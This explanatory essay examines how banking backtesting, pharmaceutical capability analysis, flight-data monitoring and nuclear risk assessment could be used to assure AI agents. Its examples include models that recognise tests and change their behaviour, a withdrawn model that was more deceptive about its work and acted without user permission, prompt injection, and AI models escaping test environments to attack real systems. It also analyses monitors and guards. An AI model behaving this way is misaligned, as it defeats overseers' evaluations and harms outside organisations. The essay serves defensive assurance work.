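# Using safety-validation methods from banking, pharmaceuticals, aviation and nuclear power to assure AI systems

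## Four industries' safety methods and what AI assurance asks of them

Safety validation means checking whether a risky system is as safe as the people responsible for it claim. Four regulated industries have long done this. Banks compare their forecasts of trading losses with the actual losses, drug manufacturers measure how much their products vary, airlines study recordings of ordinary flights, and nuclear engineers calculate how a reactor accident could unfold and how often to expect one. Governments and AI developers now look to these industries for ways to check whether an AI system is safe enough to use. How much these methods help depends on whether the assumptions behind each one still hold for AI systems.

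The comparison became a matter of public policy in the autumn of 2026. That summer, AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, had escaped their controlled environments and attacked outside targets, as Japan Today recounted in *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. On 17 September, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, as Lee reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026). Eleven days later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI made the rigour of aviation and nuclear power its long-term goal but conceded that AI would struggle to match it, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

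Much of the public argument is about institutions. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) recommends the kind of peer review that American nuclear firms set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Experts in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* favour a global body like the one that governs civil aviation. Such bodies would still need a method for telling safe systems from unsafe ones.

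### The four methods

Backtesting tests whether a bank's own model of its trading risk forecasts accurately. Its best-known form comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes standards for bank regulators. The bank uses its model to forecast a value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 1%. It then counts the days when its actual loss was larger. Supervisors use the count to decide how much capital the bank must hold and whether they still trust the model.

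Drug manufacturers use process capability analysis to check whether a production process can keep its output within specification limits, which are the most extreme acceptable values of a measured property, such as the amount of active ingredient in a tablet. They measure samples from production and calculate a capability index, which compares the spread of the measurements with the distance from their average to the nearest limit. If that distance is too small relative to the spread, the manufacturer has reason to adjust the process before it produces a bad batch.

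In flight-data monitoring, an airline routinely analyses the data its aircraft record on ordinary flights to find unsafe patterns that did not lead to an accident. American airlines call this flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). Software searches the recordings for values beyond a preset limit, such as excessive speed on approach, and the airline uses the results to change its training or procedures.

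The nuclear industry uses probabilistic risk assessment for accidents that are too rare to count. Engineers identify the ways a reactor could suffer serious damage, then estimate how often each would occur by combining data on smaller events, such as pump and valve failures, loss of outside power and operator mistakes. The results help owners and regulators decide which weaknesses to fix first, and engineers can produce them before a plant starts operating.

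All four industries also use AI in their own safety work, but the subject here is applying their methods to AI. An airline might use a machine-learning model to examine its flying, by training it to pick out odd landings from flight data. An AI developer might instead use a method from aviation to examine its AI, by recording what its agents do on ordinary tasks and searching the records for actions beyond a preset limit. The two uses overlap in places. For example, a bank that forecasts its losses with a machine-learning model has to backtest that model like any other.

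### Assurance, evaluation and safety case

Assurance means justified confidence, backed by evidence that others can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Writers on AI often define it more broadly. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) defines it as a process that should also make a system's results fair, unbiased and explainable to a layman. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls it the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended. The narrower definition focuses on safety and the stated use, because a system can perform as its developer intended and still be dangerous when used elsewhere.

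"Validation" also has more than one meaning. Batarseh and colleagues adopted a definition under which validation checks a system against its specified requirements. The Singapore Consensus calls that check verification, and uses validation to mean checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users or society. The gap between meeting the specification and meeting those needs is usually small for a drug tablet, but it can be most of the problem for an AI system, because nobody has fully written down how the system should behave.

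An evaluation is a test of an AI system under conditions chosen by the tester. Evaluations are repeatable and can be run before release, which is why nearly all developers run them. Their weakness is that the results may not predict how a system behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues' Singapore Consensus describes consistent gaps between what benchmarks, which are standardised evaluations, suggest about agents and what those agents do reliably on real tasks. It also reports that some models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This difficulty has no close parallel in the older industries; a tablet, for example, dissolves the same way whether or not a chemist is watching. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence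 of the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what people intend.

Assurance also depends on whether the tester evaluated the whole AI system or only the model, the trained program at its core. The system adds tools, filters, permissions and an interface. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found few evaluations of the whole agent as opposed to the model inside it, and only four products with a safety document specific to the agent. The index covers what developers disclose, so their private testing may be more thorough. But outsiders can't check private testing, so it adds little to assurance as defined above.

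A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Evaluation results can serve as evidence, as could the output of any of the four industrial methods. Safety cases entered formal use in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presented them as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think those systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

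Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases lack much of the method behind safety cases in the older industries. In those industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, identify the hazards, and maintain the argument until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases have mostly focused on deployment, and they rest on testers having found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, and that testing is one step among many. They acknowledge that some of the AI literature mentions earlier stages, though in little detail.

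Their objection also applies to methods other than safety cases. The usual reason for adopting safety cases is their record in dangerous industries, but that record is a reason only if developers also adopt the techniques responsible for it. A developer who borrows backtesting or capability indices should likewise show that they have adopted the techniques that made those methods work in their original industries.

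Practice has since changed somewhat. OpenAI's September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards and penalties. This moves the safety argument earlier, into development, but the guidelines leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, though this is the company's description of its own conduct.

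### How AI systems differ from reactors, aircraft and tablets

Current AI systems accept almost any input, whereas a tablet press has a handful of settings and a reactor's designers can list the states in which it is meant to run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as working in open-ended domains, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system.

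Developers adjust an AI model's numerical weights over many examples until its outputs are good enough. No engineer writes the resulting rules, so an examiner has no written design of the model's behaviour to check it against. Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report names two failures that can result: a model may break down on inputs unlike those in its training, or it may learn a goal that fits the training data but is wrong elsewhere.

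The same request can produce different outputs because AI systems commonly choose each piece of text partly by chance. Industrial statistics is designed to deal with such variation. But while a chemist can measure a tablet in milligrams, an agent's output is a series of actions that somebody must first judge acceptable or not. Results can also shift with the test's set-up, and the Singapore Consensus asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment and the criteria for success.

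AI models can also be replaced quickly. OpenAI had a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model ready for release within a month of the original. The commentator thezvi called this cycle too fast in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026 after internal tests. Compared with its predecessor, the new model was more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission. A newer version can be less safe than the old one, so one version's good safety record can't be assumed to apply to the next.

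Finally, some users want an AI system to do harm, and other people try to turn it against its owner. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants hidden instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Pumps and valves fail through wear, whereas an attacker looks for the worst moment to cause a failure and repeats whatever works. The frequency of failure therefore depends on how hard people are trying as well as on the system. The older industries offer limited guidance on this point. Feakins and colleagues observe that engineers have historically treated safety cases and security cases as separate domains.

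### An invented agent and three assumptions

The calculations all use one example, an AI agent that does 1,000 tasks a day for a company, such as reading documents, updating records and sending messages. The agent and its figures are invented. It fails when it acts outside its permissions, for instance by opening a file it isn't authorized to open. If it fails on one task in 10,000, the company should expect 0.1 failures a day, or about 36 a year.

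That average means little by itself, because any conclusion drawn from it depends on three assumptions that recur in all four industrial methods. The industries do not meet these assumptions perfectly either. For example, market losses cluster in a crisis, and one flood can disable several pumps.

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability of both is then the product of the two separate probabilities:

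P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Suppose the example agent's failures are independent. The probability of a day with no failures is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. Over 90 days, or 90,000 tasks, the probability of no failures is about 0.01%, so 90 days without a failure would be strong evidence that the true rate is lower than one in 10,000.

Now suppose that all the failures have a common source. On one day in 1,000, at random, a misleading document enters the company's files and causes 100 tasks to fail. The average is still 0.1 failures a day, but the probability of 90 days without a failure is now 0.999 to the 90th power, or about 91%. The company would learn almost nothing from the same record of 90,000 tasks without a failure. Copies of one model share their weaknesses, so this pattern is a serious possibility for AI agents.

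Conditions are stable if whatever produced the evidence still produces the behaviour that the evidence is meant to predict. A drug manufacturer tries to keep conditions stable by using the same recipe, equipment and materials. If the example agent's developer replaces its model on day 91, the 90,000 clean tasks were completed by a system that the company no longer runs. Those tasks are useful evidence about the new system only to the extent that somebody can show that the new model resembles the old one in the relevant respects. Conditions can also change without a new model, if the company connects another tool or its staff come to trust the agent and give it more delicate work.

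An operational profile is the mix of tasks and conditions that a system meets in real use, with their frequencies. Say that the example agent fails on one in 100,000 tasks that only involve reading, and on one in 1,000 tasks that involve changing records. The same agent then has very different failure rates under different profiles:

| Reading tasks | Record-changing tasks | Expected failures per day | Roughly one failure every |
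|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.109 | 9 days |
| 50% | 50% | 0.505 | 2 days |

An evaluation made up almost entirely of reading tasks would miss most of this. The remedy is to test on the profile the system will actually meet, which somebody must first write down. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reports that existing approaches do not fully formalise even the operational envelope, the limits within which an agent is authorised and validated to work. An envelope sets out which tasks are allowed, but estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how often each task occurs, and nobody knows that yet for a newly released general-purpose agent.

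## How much testing a claim of rare failure needs

Testing works best when a company knows exactly what mix of tasks the example agent will meet, tests it on that mix, and keeps conditions stable, and when the agent's failures are independent. Even then, the rarer the failure, the more trials the company needs before it can claim to have ruled it out, and the rarest failures would take more trials than it can run.

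### The rule of three

If the agent fails on each task with probability p, the probability that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To support a claim that the example agent fails on fewer than one task in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 tasks without a failure, which is 30 days of work.

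The 95% confidence means that if the agent's true failure rate were one in 10,000 or worse, it would get through 30,000 tasks without a failure at most 5% of the time. A company that wants 99% confidence needs about 46,000 clean tasks. If it wants 95% confidence but allows one failure during the test, it needs about 47,000 tasks.

Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. An agent with a tenth of the target failure rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. Developers therefore have to build a system much safer than they hope to claim, or run a longer test that tolerates a few failures.

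### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's best-known safety target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made this argument about software that controls aircraft and reactors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

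Some engineers hoped to shorten testing by measuring how a program's failure rate falls as they remove faults, then extending the trend to predict the rate after further repairs. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six experimental programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that kept each program from reaching the target failure rate would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

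Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why debugging has diminishing returns. Testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. In test data from one command and control system, the ratio of total testing time to the average time to the next failure rose from 22 after 40 failures to 70 after 130.

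Redundancy doesn't remove the need for this testing. Suppose that three separately written programs vote on every output, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two or more will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can confirm the independence without measuring how often the programs fail together, which takes as much testing as before. The assumption was false in less reliable programs, where researchers could check it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini gave one reason, which is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so programmers who work separately still make mistakes in the same places. A company that uses one language model to check another has the same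 problem, and probably a worse one if both models learned from similar data.

Butler and Finelli allowed one theoretical exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the million-year test takes about 16 months. They saw little use for this in flight control, where software handles ten or more inputs a second. AI agents may fit the exception better. The example agent does only 1,000 tasks a day, and its developer can run many copies at once. Supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take 125 billion tasks without a failure. At an assumed cost of one cent per task, the test would be possible but very expensive, at $1.25 billion.

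Returning to the subject after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They warned that confidence would then depend on whether the testing software was trustworthy, including the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct. No team of people could judge 125 billion tasks, so the oracle for the example agent would have to be another program. If that program overlooks one kind of unauthorized action, a longer test will not reveal the mistake. A longer test also will not help if the agent recognizes the simulation and behaves better there.

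Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can feasibly collect. Some readers had thought they were claiming a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

### What prior evidence adds

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge, called the prior, with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper represents the prior with two numbers, a and b. After a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

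P = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

They represent an observer with no useful prior knowledge by, in effect, setting a to 1 and b to 0. The formula then reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t), so an agent that has gone 30 days without a failure has an even chance of going another 30. With the same prior, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/n after n trials without a failure, which matches the rule of three.

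If a stays at 1, b acts like failure-free experience the observer already has. If the example agent's developer can justify a prior equivalent to 20,000 failure-free tasks, the developer needs only 10,000 more to support a failure rate below one in 10,000. That takes ten days instead of 30, so prior evidence can be very useful for modest claims.

Failure-free testing does much less to support claims of extreme reliability than it does for modest ones. Littlewood and Strigini imagined an observer who watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that would justify this conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance of lasting that long, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

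A strong prior therefore needs evidence of its own. A developer might point to a development process that has always produced safe systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, if nothing else is known about the process, n successes in n projects give an expected probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%, leaving an 8% chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software products are.

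### When evidence carries over to a new version

The most relevant prior evidence for a new version of a system is usually the record of the version it replaces. Engineers in other fields often rely on such records when they change one part of a proven design. They test the new part and use their understanding of how the parts interact to argue that the whole is at least as safe as before.

Littlewood and Strigini accepted this reasoning only for designs with simple, well-understood interactions. In ordinary software, a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. They cited evidence that in some large systems, another repair eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time.

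AI models are a harder case because further training can change weights throughout a model, and no engineer can read the changes and say which behaviours they affect. A worked example shows what a short test of an updated model can achieve. Suppose that the company is 90% sure that an update left the example agent's failure rate negligible, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the update made it worse. The value of 3,000 clean tasks depends on how much worse:

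| Failure rate if the update did harm | Doubt before testing | Doubt after 3,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| One in 10,000 | 10% | 7.6% |

Three days of testing would nearly rule out a large deterioration but would reveal little about a small one. The old version's record justifies the 90%, but it can't remove the remaining doubt, however long it is. The doubt can start lower only if somebody shows that the update could not have affected the behaviour in question. That is easier if the company has changed only the colour of a button than if the developer has retrained the model.

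A company that carries over no evidence from earlier versions must test each new one from scratch, which takes 30 days for the example agent. If the developer releases a new model every month, each version will finish its test just as its replacement arrives.

### A proposed certificate for AI systems

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certificate that AI systems would need before use. They observe that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe, but don't specify what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. Under their scheme, a public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input variations, ε, that the system must tolerate, such as sensor noise or changes of wording. The developer would then test the system, which would pass only if the upper bound on its failure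 rate was no higher than δ. The developer would have to repeat the test with the same δ and ε after any significant update.

The test uses a method called RoMA, which Levy developed in earlier work with Guy Katz. It applies to neural networks that sort inputs into categories, such as images with and without a pedestrian, and report their confidence in each category:

1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly and generate random variations of it within ε.
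2. For each variation, record the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, try to transform them mathematically so that they do.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would cross the threshold for a failure.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many randomly chosen inputs in a category and averages the results. It then calculates an upper bound using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

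The rule of three only counts failures, whereas RoMA also measures how close each output came to failing, so it can estimate a failure rate from a sample that contains no failures. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that the bell curve continues beyond the observed scores. On a normal distribution, a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average. A sample of a few thousand scores will almost never include anything that extreme, so the check in step 3 can't show whether the curve is accurate in the range where such rare failures occur.

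The experiments that Levy and Perl cite come from earlier papers and concern much more frequent failures. RoMA's estimates for small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with about 300 neurons each, were within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In two cases from another experiment, which added random typing errors to text, RoMA estimated that language models withstood 94.44% and 93.94% of the variations, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. These are good results for systems that fail on about 6% of variations, but an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

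Levy and Perl nevertheless choose one in a billion per hour as δ for their case study, an automatic braking system that must detect pedestrians. They divide the permitted risk among glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often a car would meet it. This is a sensible use of an operational profile, but they report no measurements from a braking system and leave a full test on a real one to future work.

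Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample required for 99% confidence in a one-in-a-billion rate, but they don't give the result. The formula n = ln(1/0.01) / (2δ²), where δ is one in a billion, gives about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if RoMA finds no risk in any of them. Processing them at a billion images a second would take 73 years. The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality is very inefficient for rare events. Simply counting failures would give the same confidence after 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but not that it makes their own example impractical.

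RoMA estimates a probability for each image, while the target is a rate per hour. If the camera took ten images a second and every misread image counted as a failure, the network could misread no more than about one image in 36 trillion to meet the target. A car may brake safely despite one misread image, but certifying the network on that basis would require a model of how misread images lead to collisions.

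The method would also be hard to apply to the example agent. Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail the check for a normal distribution when the variations are typing errors, so RoMA can't give a formal guarantee in those cases. An agent that completes a task through a series of actions also doesn't produce a single confidence score for a wrong answer. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε.

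Levy and Perl's division of labour is still useful without RoMA. An authority could set a limit of one failure in 10,000 tasks and publish the mix of tasks to test on. The developer could then show that the agent completes 30,000 of them without a failure. Anyone with access to the agent could repeat the test, and everyone would know how much risk the authority had accepted.

### Where the one-in-a-billion figure comes from

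Levy and Perl treat aviation as proof that regulators can set and verify numerical safety limits for highly complex systems. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that aviation's one-in-a-billion target excluded software faults. Engineers can apply this target to physical parts because they have data on how often those parts break. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes.

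Aviation's software standard, DO-178 (currently DO-178C), prescribes a development process instead of a measured failure rate. Developers must trace each requirement through to the code and tests, with stricter checks where a failure would have more severe consequences. Littlewood and Strigini quoted the explanation in earlier editions, which said that the committee had looked for a way to set numerical requirements but found that available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level.

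Some other standards do ask for statistical tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, highly recommends them for validating the most critical software, with the caveat that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini criticized DO-178 for demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting evidence that could not establish it. Defenders of the standard have argued that if this probability can't be measured, a process is the best anyone can require. The record gives them some support, as Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. Littlewood and Strigini answered in 2011 that a good process is instead evidence about the probability that the software contains no faults at all. They wanted engineers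 to state that probability openly and collect data on how often each practice succeeds.

Levy and Perl know that DO-178C depends on inspecting code, and they propose sampling as a substitute for networks that nobody can inspect. Their certificate would be a new kind of evidence, because it would use aviation's target failure rate without the process behind aviation's safety record.

### Confidence from the rest of the system

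If tests of an AI model can't justify enough confidence, designers can look for it in the rest of the system, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, drawing on long experience with critical systems. Assurance of conventional software depends largely on developers understanding how it works. They lack that understanding of machine-learning components, so they rely instead on random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give "very low confidence".

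Their main remedy is a guard, a separate and simpler component that checks the AI's behaviour as it runs and steps in when the AI breaks a rule. This works when checking an action is easier than choosing one. They also suggest a backup built differently from the main component, but warn that nobody can say how much safety it adds, because the two may fail together.

For the example agent, the guard could be a short conventional program that compares every file request with a list of permissions. Suppose the agent attempts something unauthorized on one task in 10,000, and engineers who have examined the guard are 99% sure it has no faults. Even if a faulty guard would miss every attempt, the probability of an unauthorized action on any task is at most 1% of one in 10,000, or one in a million. This calculation requires only that the doubt about the guard is unrelated to how often the agent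 misbehaves, not that the agent and the guard fail independently. Supporting the same figure by testing would take three million clean tasks, or more than eight years at the agent's normal pace.

Levy and Perl, by contrast, believe that sampling can provide quantified confidence in a network whose workings nobody understands. They are right for modest failure rates, since 30,000 tasks without a failure, drawn from a realistic mix, are good evidence for a rate below one in 10,000. Bloomfield and Rushby's judgement is more convincing for the critical systems they have in mind, where the tolerable rate is thousands of times lower. The two proposals are also compatible, since Levy and Perl would add a monitor that switches a vehicle to a safe manoeuvre when conditions move outside the certified range.

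A guard can enforce only the rules that someone has written. The permissions check would not stop the example agent from sending an insulting message to a customer it is allowed to contact. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it harder to identify such hazards than to check that software follows its specification, and they attribute all failures of modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not cover the hazards. Their example is the Boeing 737's MCAS flight-control software, whose requirements did not cover the failure of a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed.

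## Nuclear analysis of accidents before they happen

Nuclear engineers have to judge a power reactor's safety mostly by analysis, because they cannot measure it by causing repeated meltdowns. They use deterministic analysis to check whether the plant would survive each accident on a list of serious accidents, and probabilistic analysis to estimate how often the plant would fail to survive. AI developers could use either method, but both depend on knowing what can go wrong and whether one fault could disable several safeguards.

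### Accidents a plant must survive

A design-basis accident is one that a plant's designers must assume will happen. The classic example is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water through the reactor. The designers calculate what the plant would do next, using pessimistic assumptions, and must show that the results stay within fixed limits. In the United States, for example, the metal tubes that hold the fuel must not exceed 1,204°C. The calculation does not take into account how unlikely the break is.

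The designers must also assume that any one piece of safety equipment fails during the accident. If cooling the reactor takes one emergency pump, the plant needs at least two. Boeing's MCAS software, which relied on a single sensor, would not have met this single-failure requirement.

Both rules serve a broader principle called defence in depth, which means building several layers of protection so that if one fails, the next can still prevent or limit harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five layers. Careful design and operation prevent most faults, and control systems correct those that still occur. If these layers fail, emergency systems deal with the design-basis accidents. Further equipment and procedures limit the damage from worse accidents, and emergency services protect the public if radioactive material escapes.

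None of this requires a failure probability, which is useful for AI because developers rarely have good estimates. Suppose the example agent's company has three safeguards against harmful actions. Containment restricts which files and networks the agent can reach, a monitoring program checks what the agent is trying to do, and a human reviewer must approve anything the monitor lets through. As its design-basis accident, the company could assume that the agent tries to send confidential records to an outsider. Engineers would then switch off each safeguard in turn and check that the others still stop the message. If the monitor reads only the records that the containment software produces, switching off containment leaves the monitor with nothing to check, and only the reviewer can stop the message.

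The single-failure requirement does not cover accidents in which several things go wrong. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted. To decide which combinations of failures deserve attention, engineers need a rough estimate of how likely each one is.

### Event trees and fault trees

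In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

An event tree works forward from an initiating event, such as the loss of a plant's outside power supply. The tree branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. Backup generators start or they don't, and then emergency pumps run or they don't. Engineers multiply the yearly frequency of the initiating event, f, by the probabilities along a path:

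accidents per year = f × P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A failed) × …

A fault tree works backward from a failure, such as no cooling water reaching the reactor, to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and engineers multiply their probabilities if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures that are each enough alone, and engineers can add their probabilities if these are small. Engineers often use the results as the probabilities for the branches of an event tree.

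WASH-1400 estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. More usefully, it found that small leaks, equipment faults and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that had dominated safety rules. Three Mile Island, four years later, began with a fairly ordinary fault in the plant's water supply. A 1978 review for the regulator concluded that the study's method was sound but that it had understated its uncertainty. Part of that uncertainty arose because many of the probabilities rested on expert judgement.

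### An event tree for the example agent

Suppose that the example agent attempts a seriously harmful action on 100 risky tasks a year. Containment fails on 1 attempt in 100. The monitor misses 1 in 10 of the attempts that get past containment, and the reviewer misses 1 in 10 of those that get past the monitor. With these invented numbers, the expected number of accidents is:

100 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year

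That is one accident a century. But the monitor and the reviewer may both rely on the same log of the agent's actions. If a fault makes the log incomplete, and each of them now misses half of the attempts, the result is:

100 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 a year

The company should now expect an accident every four years, which is 25 times as often. The event tree shows where the 100 attempts end:

| What stops the attempt | Attempts per year with a good log | Attempts per year with a faulty log |
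|---|---|---|
| Containment | 99 | 99 |
| Monitor | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The company might not notice for years. Even with the faulty log, it has a 78% chance of getting through the first year without an accident.

Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the whole problem either, even if each measurement were accurate. If the log is faulty for a tenth of the year, the monitor and the reviewer each miss 14% of attempts on average. Multiplying those averages gives about 0.02 accidents a year, but the correct figure is 0.034 because the monitor and the reviewer tend to fail at the same times.

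### One cause behind several failures

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, including systems meant to back each other up.

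Even when few failures have a shared cause, those few can account for most of the cases in which all the backups fail together. If two emergency pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and fail independently, both will fail once in a million attempts. If 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also stops the other, both will fail about once in 20,000 attempts, or 50 times as often. A third identical pump would barely help if the same cause stops it too.

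Fault trees help engineers find shared causes of failure, because the same event appears in more than one branch. For the example agent, "log is incomplete" would appear under both "monitor misses the action" and "reviewer misses the action". Nuclear designers reduce this risk by putting equipment in separate rooms, giving it separate power supplies and using different designs for the same job. The agent's company could give the reviewer a record from a separate source, such as the outgoing mail server. It could also base the monitor on a different model, although Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs.

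### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI models from several developers broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking skills that should have taken place in isolated environments. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, reported that Irregular, a contractor that runs such tests for Meta, had mistakenly left Meta's model connected to the internet. Irregular told them this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular later gave the same explanation for incidents at Google and OpenAI.

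If Irregular is right, the incidents at the four developers had a common cause. One contractor's mistake could affect all four, although they are competitors with separate models and safety teams, and an outsider might have treated their tests as independent checks. Estimates of how often such tests go wrong should also count the incidents as one failure of test design. Anthropic's first review found three cases in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That average is a poor guide to the risk of the next test, because all four affected evaluations that Anthropic had found by September came from the same outside partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

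The mistake probably weakened more than one safeguard within each test as well. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. This gave the models reason to treat every computer they could reach as part of the exercise. The open connection therefore removed the isolation and also made the models' caution about real targets less useful. The tests would have failed the nuclear single-failure requirement, because one wrong setting was enough to let the models reach real systems.

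The evidence for a single cause comes mainly from Irregular, which has an interest in attributing the incidents to one problem that it has already fixed. In early August the company declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected other clients. The explanation also doesn't cover that year's attack on Hugging Face, which SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* separates from these incidents. In that attack, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Developers who change contractors would remove one common cause but would still be exposed to that kind of escape.

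The same SC Media commentary recommends that contracts let a customer find out later whether its tests ran on a faulty configuration, which would require a record of the exact set-up behind each test. Such records would make common causes easier to trace, but only after the first failure. To find common causes earlier, developers would have to compare their contractors, software and settings before the tests begin, and competitors may be reluctant to share that information.

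### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

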